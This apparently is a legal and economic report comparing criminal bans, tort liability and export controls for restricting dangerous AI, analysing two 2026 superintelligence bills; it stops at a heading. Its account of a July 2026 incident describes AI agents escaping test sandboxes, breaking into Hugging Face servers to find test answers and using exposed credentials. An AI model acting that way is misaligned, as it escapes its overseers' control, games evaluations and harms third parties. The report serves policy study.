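# Criminal bans, civil liability and export controls as ways to restrict dangerous AI development

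## What are the three legal tools, and what can they restrict?

A government that wants to stop or slow dangerous work on artificial intelligence (AI) can make the work a crime, let people sue over it, or require a licence before chips, software or know-how reach foreigners. Governments have already applied such tools to human cloning, biological weapons, nuclear power and encryption software. The tools differ in who enforces them, when they apply, and what sanctions they carry.

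A criminal offence is conduct that the state prosecutes. Prosecutors act after someone has committed an offence, and they must prove a wrongful act and, in most cases, a culpable state of mind. Punishments range from fines to loss of liberty, according to the law journal Just Security. Companies can commit crimes too. The former Australian policy adviser Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that a conviction, unlike damages, publicly condemns the conduct and can support an order to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision. A legislature can also make it a crime to build or possess something dangerous, which allows prosecutors to act before anyone gets hurt.

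Civil liability is a duty to pay for harm, or to stop an activity, that a court imposes in a lawsuit. A private plaintiff usually starts the case, normally after suffering a loss, and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Most such suits rest on tort, the largely judge-made law of wrongful injury. A statute can add a private right of action, which lets private persons sue over a breach of that statute.

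An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain places or people without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover technology with both civilian and military uses. The exporter has to apply for a licence before the deal goes ahead, and BIS can stop the deal without a trial by refusing. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can be criminally prosecuted.

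Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, a standing agency supervises a whole line of business, at home and abroad, through licences, inspections and administrative fines. The European Union's AI Act is of this kind because it lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

### The July 2026 incident

The choice among these tools became urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. No human had told them to. Slabe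 reports that outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model that act on their own) on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI (2026) added in an update that the models had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed intrusions by their own models.

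Officials have proposed or used all three tools. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited these incidents in support of a September bill, MeriTalk reported. Under the bill, people who build AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks could face 20 years in prison, according to its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the government to back a ban, but it declined, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law. The US government had already used export controls in June, before the incident, to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, according to Lawfare.

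### The stages of AI work

A law has to apply to something people do. Developers buy specialised chips, tens of thousands for the largest models, and run them for weeks or months to train a model. Researchers work out the methods and often publish them. Training produces the model weights, the numbers the model has learned, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or post them for anyone to download. People then use the model, and some of them use it to do harm.

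| Stage | Criminal offence | Civil liability | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Good for large stocks, if a statute sets a limit | Poor: a chip sale by itself injures nobody | Good: few makers, and physical goods that must cross a border |
| Training runs | Good for huge runs in visible data centres, poor for small ones | Poor: nobody has a loss to sue over yet | Indirect, by way of the chips |
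| Research and publication | Poor: ideas copy easily, and free-speech law protects many of them | Poor: many steps lie between a paper and an injury | Partial: covers some unpublished know-how, but little that is already public |
| Stored weights | Good against thieves | Partial: a careless keeper may owe damages after a theft | Good while the weights stay secret, poor once anyone can download them |
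| Access to a running model | Partial: a statute can forbid the provider to offer it | Good if the access leads to injury, since the provider is easy to find | Partial and contested |
| Harmful use | Good against a person who means harm | Good if the victim can find someone able to pay | Poor: the harm often involves no transfer abroad |

Export controls apply only when something reaches a foreign place or person. A US company that trains a dangerous model in the United States, on chips it already owns and with American staff, may never need a licence.

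Civil liability is strongest late in the sequence, where there is a victim, but even there some forms of it don't cover every harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Product liability, which covers defective goods, might also apply, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, product liability would not cover harm from a model that nobody sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan's examples are a company's internal use of a model, the theft of weights and many open releases. The July incident is such a case, because the model that drove it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Models on the market pose a different difficulty, because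 a model maker, a cloud provider, a business that customised the model and a user may all have contributed to one injury.

A legislature can criminalise any stage of AI development, including the early stages, before there is a victim who could sue in tort. Violations are hard to prove, however, because the same data centre and chips can train a model for drug discovery or one for breaking into banks. Investigators can find a large data centre, but a prosecutor would have to show which kind of model it was training.

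### The ladder of fault

Each of these laws must also specify what fault it requires, meaning the state of mind a person must have to be held responsible. American criminal lawyers usually start from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the code's four terms from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. In this report, "intent" covers both purpose and knowledge. A law can also impose strict liability, which requires no fault.

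A lab whose hacking agents escape a test sandbox and damage another company's servers has acted with intent if its managers told the agents to break in or knew that they were practically certain to. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya sees no sign of such intent in the July incident. It points out that the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, so the offence may not cover a lab that releases such a system recklessly or negligently.

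Suppose a manager had read that agents reached the internet in an earlier test, and ran the test again behind the same barrier because a deadline was near. That would be reckless, because the manager knew of a serious risk and went ahead where a reasonable person would not have. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the American lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) say they think a prosecutor could plausibly argue this about what happened in July under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One provision punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. They think switching off safeguards while leaving a link to the outside could count as reckless.

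The first half of that provision is hard to apply because the access must be intentional, and it was the models that gained access. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread across a network without further direction. The court upheld his conviction. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, while OpenAI used a sandbox to keep its models away from them. No court has ruled on the point. Slabe concludes that no current offence squarely fits, because an AI is neither a legal person nor an employee whose acts and intentions the law could attribute to the company.

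Lawyers also disagree about how much awareness recklessness requires. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a prosecution would succeed. The university's Tech Policy Lab quotes him as saying that to be "reckless", the company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur". That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of "knowingly", and a prosecutor who had to prove only a known and unjustifiable risk would have an easier case. Lawyers could also argue over what OpenAI knew. By its own account, an internal team saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. Lawyers developed the levels of fault for individuals, and these don't settle whether a company "knew" of a risk when one team had seen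 it but the people in charge had not.

If the manager never saw the earlier report, but a careful lab would have read its logs, the lab was negligent. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and that changes with events. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that under English law OpenAI may not have been negligent in July, if the flaw in its software was not reasonably evident, but that later escapes would be harder to excuse. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped again in September despite its security upgrades, and that the company paused training. Conduct that was merely unlucky can thus become careless, and perhaps reckless, within a few months.

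Finally, under strict liability, the lab must pay even if it did everything right and the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody could have found. In the classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, a mill owner had to pay after his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through old shafts, even though he had not known that the shafts connected with the mine. The rule covers things "likely to do mischief" if they escape, which seems to fit a hacking agent, but English courts have since confined it to isolated escapes from land. According to UK Human Rights Blog, they are unlikely to extend it to AI as long as negligence law can handle most incidents. Calo told Axios that US courts are also unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

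### Four standards of comparison

A law is enforceable if someone can detect a breach, prove it, and impose a sanction that matters to the offender. In the 2026 incidents, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues, and learned of it only because Anthropic reviewed its own records. Victims who know of a breach do not always sue. Hugging Face instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry.

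Legitimacy depends on who made the rule and how it treats the people it binds. They should be able to learn its terms in advance and contest a decision before someone independent. Lawfare cites its senior editor Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls already work as a "kill switch" for advanced models and have serious due process problems. This suggests that a tool can be enforceable but lack legitimacy.

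A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear the law might reach it. American courts apply the idea mainly to speech, and they have limited the effect by setting how much fault the state must prove. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, Justice Kagan (2023) held for the Supreme Court that a state punishing a threat of violence must prove the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening, and that recklessness is enough. A stricter fault requirement would have protected more innocent speakers but let more guilty ones go. AI law faces the same trade-off. OpenAI lowered its safeguards in July to measure what its models could do, and a broad offence of running models without safeguards might deter other labs from making such measurements.

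Side effects are the other unwanted results of a law, such as secrecy, relocation abroad or the loss of useful products. Ramakrishnan generally defends negligence law but expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their own models' risks. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it chose to look for them, and a company that expected such discoveries to be used against it in court would have a reason not to look.

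## When does punishing, suing or licensing work best in theory?

Economists who study law compare legal tools mainly by the incentives they create, such as an incentive for a lab to stop looking for its own accidents. They usually judge a rule by what people gain from an activity, minus the harm it does and the cost of enforcing the law. By that measure, a good rule leads a developer to go ahead with a dangerous project only if its benefits exceed its expected harm, which is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability.

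How well each approach works depends heavily on when it intervenes. Harvard economist Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) distinguishes intervention before an act (as with a licence), after the act whether or not it does harm (as with a criminal ban on training), and after harm (as with most tort suits).

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) lists four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and administrative cost. Regulation in this sense applies whether or not anyone gets hurt, so much of the comparison carries over to criminal bans and licences.

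Liability has an advantage when a company understands its risks better than the state does, because the company can choose its own precautions and pay for any harm that results. Shavell's example is an exposed live wire. An official who doesn't know how often people walk past can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there, but a court can measure an injury once it happens. A frontier developer knows its models, test results and sandbox weaknesses better than any official, which favours liability.

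That argument assumes that the developer understands the risk. When testing resumed in July, OpenAI's leaders did not know what their agents had been doing. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring official approval for frontier models, argues that the possible harms of AI are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them. Officials may find them just as hard to predict. Shavell observes that safety regulators mostly require precautions that are clearly worthwhile and easy to check, such as sprinklers in a hotel, and don't regulate details such as how much wood the hotel keeps in its basement. A rule that test machines must have no physical connection to the internet would also be clearly worthwhile and easy to check, but it would be harder to regulate how attentively staff read the logs.

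**Ability to pay.** A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up risky activities they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The largest AI developers are far richer than that, but victims may collect less than a company's balance sheet suggests. According to *Strategic judgment proofing* (2006), an entrepreneur can finance a dangerous business with secured debt, so that lenders collect before victims in a bankruptcy.

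Some injurers escape suit because victims can sue only if they know who hurt them. Shavell mentions food poisoning, and cancers that might or might not come from a nuclear leak. If an attacker consulted several AI models, some of them running on a private computer, victims would find it similarly hard to tell whom to sue. In principle, courts can make up for this by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if only one injurer in four has to pay, that one should pay four times the harm. This doesn't work for the largest harms, because a company that cannot pay for the harm itself cannot pay a multiple of it.

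**Administrative cost.** Liability costs little until someone gets hurt. Shavell guesses that if the state penalised all the dangerous behaviour that tort law now covers, it would face at least a thousand times as many cases, because most dangerous behaviour does no harm. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that negligence law is cheaper to enforce than regulation for the same reason. But individual lawsuits are expensive. By several estimates, lawyers and courts cost at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. The saving from liability is smaller for frontier AI than for driving, because a regulator would need to watch only a few companies and a few very large training runs. The saving would grow if the law also covered small models, which many more people can train.

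Liability therefore works well for harms that a developer could pay for and a victim could trace, such as damage to a hacked server, but poorly for catastrophes. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. But he also found, in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that liability and regulation generally work better together than either does alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or run out of money.

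### Deterrence, prices and prohibitions

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) founded the modern economic theory of crime. In its simplest form, a person breaks the law if the gain exceeds the expected punishment. A fine therefore deters when

p × f > g

where p is the chance of punishment, f the size of the fine and g the offender's gain. Becker also drew a conclusion about cost. Catching people is expensive and a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one, so a state can save money by raising the fine and catching fewer offenders.

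Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey the limits of relying on severe penalties. A fine can't collect more than the offender owns. If the first years in prison hurt most, doubling a sentence does not double the deterrent, and evidence on ordinary crime also suggests that making punishment more certain deters better than making it more severe. If every offence carries a very high penalty, a kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has no legal reason to spare the victim. Likewise, if every forbidden training run carried the maximum sentence, a developer who had already started one would have no legal reason to keep the model contained.

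Mistaken verdicts also weaken deterrence, because wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both narrow the gap between the expected penalty for breaking the law and the expected penalty for obeying it. If courts wrongly acquitted 20% of guilty defendants and wrongly convicted 20% of innocent ones, deterrence would fall to 60% of its full strength. Such mistakes are a real danger in AI cases, since a forbidden training run can look much like a harmless one.

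Becker's condition treats a punishment as one more cost of doing business. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which is paid for permission, like a parking fee, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing what the law forbids, like a parking ticket. A sanction makes a person's costs jump at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, according to a summary on the website Living Economics. Most people stay on the right side of a reasonable line, so drawing it correctly may matter more than setting the exact penalty. To set a price, by contrast, lawmakers have to know how large the harm is.

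Strict liability works like a price, since the developer may do as it likes if it pays for any harm it causes. A criminal ban is meant as a sanction for forbidden conduct, but a company that expects a large profit may treat a modest fine as a price and carry on.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed described three kinds of rule that the law uses to protect something once it has decided who is entitled to it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule lets them take or destroy it if they pay a value set by the state, even if the holder would have asked for more. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even when both sides want it.

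Suppose people have a right not to be put at risk by a developer's project. A property rule would require the developer to get the consent of everyone at risk. That is impossible when the risk is to the whole world, so the rule would amount to a ban, which a court could enforce by ordering the developer to stop. A liability rule would let the developer go ahead without consent and pay afterwards. A criminal ban makes the right inalienable, because a prosecutor can bring charges even if customers and neighbours were willing to take the risk. Export controls do something similar when they block a chip sale that both buyer and seller want.

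Liability thus leaves the decision to the developer, while licensing gives it to an official acting for everyone else. Calabresi and Melamed count the distribution of wealth as a separate reason for choosing one arrangement over another. It is relevant here because the profits of a risky AI project go largely to its owners, while strangers bear much of the risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a project would bring its developer $10 billion, benefit nobody else, and have a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, twice the gain, so the project should not go ahead. A developer with unlimited assets would drop it under strict liability.

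This developer has $100 billion in assets. A court cannot take more than that, so the expected liability is at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The developer proceeds and expects to be $9 billion better off, while victims and taxpayers bear the other $19 billion of expected harm. The threat of damages would outweigh the gain only if the developer had more than $1 trillion in assets.

A negligence rule helps slightly. If a safeguard cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, it saves the developer $0.9 billion in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence it saves the full $1 billion, because a developer that has taken proper care owes nothing. This effect, which appears in Shavell's 1986 model, is why a judgment-proof company may take more care under negligence. But the safeguard prevents $18 billion in expected harm, and the developer would not spend more than $1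 billion on it under either rule.

In theory, compulsory insurance would solve the problem, because a fair premium for full cover would be $20 billion, more than the project is worth. But the insurer would have to be able to pay $2 trillion, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurers are excluding more AI risks from their policies as losses mount.

Now suppose the project is a crime and the statute caps the fine at 10% of turnover. The developer's turnover is $30 billion, so the fine is at most $3 billion. At a 50% chance of conviction, the expected fine is at most $1.5 billion. Adding the expected liability brings the total to no more than $2.5 billion, so the developer still proceeds. Better policing would not be enough, since the fine would be at most $3 billion even if conviction were certain.

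Without the cap, a fine of more than $20 billion would deter the developer at the same 50% chance of conviction. That is two-thirds of the developer's annual turnover, but a company with $100 billion could pay it. The fine can be much smaller than the $1 trillion needed under liability because prosecutors can seek a fine whether or not the one-in-a-hundred disaster happens.

Forfeiture, in which the state confiscates property connected with a crime, could also close the gap. Suppose a convicted developer forfeits the $10 billion gain and pays the $3 billion fine. With a 50% chance of conviction, the expected loss is $6.5 billion, so the project is still profitable. If the court can also take chips, model weights and other property worth more than $7 billion, the expected loss exceeds $10 billion and the developer stops.

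Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argues that prison becomes useful when the fine needed to deter someone exceeds what that person has. A company can pay a fine with its shareholders' money, but a manager has to serve a prison sentence personally, so the threat of prison makes the manager weigh the risk. If the manager in charge stands to earn $40 million from the project and would give up $200 million to avoid five years in prison, the threat works when the chance of going to prison is above 20%. That is lower than the 50% chance of convicting the company, but prosecutors would have to prove the case against a particular person, who may have relied on other people's reports.

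If the project needs a licence, an official who accepts the figures would refuse it, whatever the developer's assets. The official needs to know only whether the risk is above 0.5%, the point at which expected harm equals the $10 billion gain. But a developer that already has enough chips could train the model in secret. It would then face only the penalty for working without a licence, and Becker's condition would apply again. If it cannot get the chips without a licence, the control works more like the fence around a reservoir in Shavell's example, which keeps polluters out without anyone having to catch them.

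### Where the models fail

The worked example depends on the 1% figure, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. If the true chance were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and refusing the licence would lose $8 billion in value. If it were 5%, the expected harm would be $100 billion. Courts can also misjudge risks, even after the event. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that such errors make lawsuits unpredictable and so discourage useful activity. It proposes that governments sometimes gather information in advance and set safety standards, and that companies that comply should pay lower damages or none. This would give AI developers more certainty, but would make people safer only if the government could learn enough to set good standards.

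A second difficulty is that developers act on their own estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer in the example believes the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. Even with unlimited assets, it would expect to pay only $200 million in damages, and it would go ahead. If several companies could build the same system, the most optimistic would be the most likely to try. A ban or a licence depends less on the developer's view of the danger, because the developer only has to believe that it will get caught. Still, Becker's g covers everything the offender hopes to gain, which may include more than money. A founder who expects a less careful rival to build the system first may see going ahead as a duty, and a fine larger than the profit might not deter them.

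Finally, some harms could leave no court to sue in. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) confines its analysis to catastrophes that insurers could still cover. If a larger accident killed most people or brought down the legal system, the developer's expected damages would be zero, however rich it was. Some scholars would therefore add punitive damages to smaller accidents that came close to disaster. The developer's staff would have a reason to be careful because they would be among the dead, but that reason reflects only the value of their own lives. Nobody might be left to impose criminal penalties either, so a ban can prevent this kind of harm only if it deters the developer beforehand or the authorities find the project in time.

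## How would a crime of building dangerous AI be defined?

A ban can deter developers only if they can tell what it forbids. That is difficult with superintelligence, because legislators have to describe a system that nobody has built. They also have to decide who commits the offence, what fault it requires and whether it covers work abroad. Two bills from September 2026 address these questions in detail.

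ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence as an extinction risk, drafted the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government has declined to back a ban but is open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

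The American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), a September bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but a later bill could reuse its wording. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Asked how that ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, the libertarian magazine Reason reports.

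| Element | ControlAI's UK draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned system | One that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the state | One that beats humans in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, and any system with a listed "precursor" trait |
| Conduct | Developing it, helping to develop it, deploying or operating it; automating AI research | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
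| Fault | Intent or "reckless disregard" for development; intent for the rest | Intent or recklessness |
| Maximum for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | Forced dissolution |
| Territory | Work done in substantial part in the UK | The United States |

### The banned system

ControlAI defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, although people usually describe superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans. A system that outdid every living mathematician would be legal under this definition if it posed no threat to those bodies, while a much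 narrower system might be illegal if it could shut down military and police networks.

This approach spares legislators from measuring intelligence, and it fits Sobel's case for treating superintelligence as a national security threat. But it drops the requirement, in an earlier amendment Sobel proposed, that the system act autonomously. That amendment, reproduced in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered only systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. Read literally, ControlAI's draft bill could also cover a tool that lets a hostile state's hackers cripple the police.

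A prosecutor would also struggle to prove that a system met the definition before it had done any damage. ControlAI's draft therefore restricts steps towards superintelligence. It names four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it without meaningful human control over the main steps. The draft also restricts "precursor accelerants", research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely. It names one, automated AI research, and the home secretary could add others by regulation.

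The US bill is closer to the usual meaning. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced bans systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar was broader, since it included systems that match people and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet that earlier test.

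The narrower wording may make little practical difference, because this bill bans precursors too. It defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six, Reason reports. That article and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
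- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to resist being switched off. In their first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors promised to ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

A separate part of the US bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a level the largest models passed in 2023. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

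Developers get much clearer warning from the number of operations than from the list of traits. They can estimate the number before a training run starts, but often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. But the number is a poor measure of danger, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.

### Conduct and fault

Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits the main offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to facilitate its development. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer wanted such a system, which few would admit, because the draft treats any activity designed to bring about a material improvement in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. A security company could therefore commit the offence by training a model to break into its clients'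 networks unaided, even if it only wanted to find their weaknesses before criminals did. It could not defend itself by showing that the work was meant to do good, or that it had followed a voluntary code of practice.

A person can also commit the offence through "reckless disregard". The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. It would also have to show that the developer went ahead despite the risk or failed to give it due consideration, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This standard is broader than recklessness in the Model Penal Code. A developer who never thought about the risk would be at most negligent under that code, but could face life in prison under ControlAI's draft.

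Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of superintelligence, so the draft requires the court to presume a substantial risk if the developer's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. The prosecution would still have to prove that the developer acted unreasonably, but the draft makes that easier too. The home secretary must prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding a model for precursor skills, and a relevant breach of them is enough to establish reckless disregard unless there is evidence to the contrary.

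Courts must give weight to any further precautions a developer took to prevent superintelligence, but precautions for managing such a system once it exists don't count. A lab could not, for example, rely on the strength of a sandbox meant to contain a superintelligent system.

The US bill covers a wider range of people. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the listed traits, and deployment inside a company counts, according to Reason. The ban on possession could apply to anyone who keeps a downloaded copy of such a model, and the ban on funding could apply to an investor who has never seen the code. The ban on internal deployment would cover unreleased models such as the prototype in the July incident.

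The fault requirement would protect some of these people, though the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If courts read "reckless" as the Model Penal Code does, an investor would be guilty only if they knew of a serious risk that their money was funding a banned system and ignored it. But the sponsors have publicly said that today's models have some of the banned traits, so people who fund or run frontier labs might find it hard to claim they didn't know of the risk.

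### Defences and penalties

ControlAI's draft makes individuals answerable for what their employers do. Anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or takes part in work that contributes to it, is treated as having committed it too. This could include a junior engineer as well as a chief executive. To avoid conviction, the engineer would have to show that they lacked intent, could not reasonably have known what the work might amount to, and took all reasonable steps to stay out of it. Seniority makes no difference to guilt, but the judge would have to consider it when sentencing.

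Such broad liability could discourage labs from examining their own models. ControlAI tries to prevent this by requiring a self-reporting scheme, so that people who took the right precautions can report accidents without fear of charges. Offenders who inform on others before coming under investigation could also get reduced liability. Whistleblowers would have anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

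These schemes have gaps. The home secretary would have six months to set them up, but the offences would take effect after three, so for up to three months a lab could be prosecuted for an accident without having a scheme to report it under. Whistleblowers would also be immune only from prosecution under Part 4 of the draft, which deals with enforcement, while the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the scheme is meant to remove the fear of prosecution, and Parliament could easily correct it.

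The draft sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system, and for automating AI research. The maximum fine for companies follows the formula in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023. A court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover while the offence continued. It would also have to confiscate the model weights, training data, code and hardware involved, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them. Destruction may be the greater threat because a fine capped at 10% of turnover may not deter a developer on its own, as in the earlier worked example.

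As well as prosecution, ControlAI's proposal would allow the home secretary to suspend an activity on a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law, or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction could halt the work of a developer who had broken no rule, for up to six months at a time. These powers resemble the suspension of a licence. They would let the government act while lawyers were still arguing about whether a system met the definition.

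The US penalties are more severe for companies and less severe for individuals. A company could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum for individuals as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The nuclear penalty is in fact higher. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces 25 years to life in prison. Twenty years is the maximum for a different federal crime, helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power. The AI bill therefore sets lighter sentences but a lower bar for fault, since it requires only recklessness and the nuclear offence requires knowledge. The nuclear offence is also easier to define. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and is principally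 meant to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. This clearly excludes a reactor that makes electricity, but a similar test would be hard to apply to a general AI model because it has no single principal purpose.

The offences in ControlAI's draft apply only where a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the UK. An executive in California who directs such work in London counts as carrying it out in London. Work done wholly abroad is not an offence, but the draft would require the government to seek a treaty to cover it. The US bill also calls for international agreements. American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

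### One research project under both bills

Suppose a London lab with an annual turnover of £2 billion sets 500 AI agents to work on its next coding model. The agents propose experiments, write the training code, test the results and choose what to try next. Staff read a summary every Friday. Nobody at the lab wants superintelligence, and the agents work in a secure sandbox.

Under ControlAI's draft, the staff who set up this project would probably commit the offence of automating AI research. The offence covers projects in which AI systems do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy", meaning that they help to determine the methods and no human has specified or approved those methods before each material stage. The Friday summaries come too late to count as approval. The prosecution would not have to prove that the project risked producing superintelligence. The staff could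 face life in prison, and the company a fine of up to £200 million, plus about £274,000 for each day that the project continued. A start-up with a turnover of £5 million could owe £18 million.

The lab could avoid this offence by having a researcher approve the methods before each stage. That would slow the project, which is presumably the intention. But the draft doesn't specify how carefully the researcher must review the methods, so the lab might comply by having someone click "approve" every few hours.

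Even with proper approval, the lab might still be guilty of reckless development. Better coding models tend to be better at hacking, and if the new model could break into computers unaided much more easily than its predecessor, the court would have to presume a substantial risk. The verdict would then depend on whether a reasonable lab would have gone ahead and whether this lab had followed the prescribed precautions. If it had followed them and reported the improvement, the self-reporting scheme might protect it. Moving the computers to Iceland would not remove the lab's liability while staff in London still ran the project.

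If the lab were in San Francisco, human approval would make no difference under the US bill, because the offence depends on what the agents can do. If they could automate AI research, the lab could not legally possess them, even if it stopped the project and used them only to design bridges. An investor who knowingly paid for them or a customer who kept a copy could also be guilty. To comply, the lab would have to remove the ability or delete the model. If training the agents took more than 10^25 operations, the pause would also apply.

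The British lab could therefore avoid committing the automation offence by changing how its staff supervise the agents. The American lab would have to change the agents themselves, and researchers may not know how to reliably remove one ability without damaging others that customers want.

### Do the bills ban today's models?

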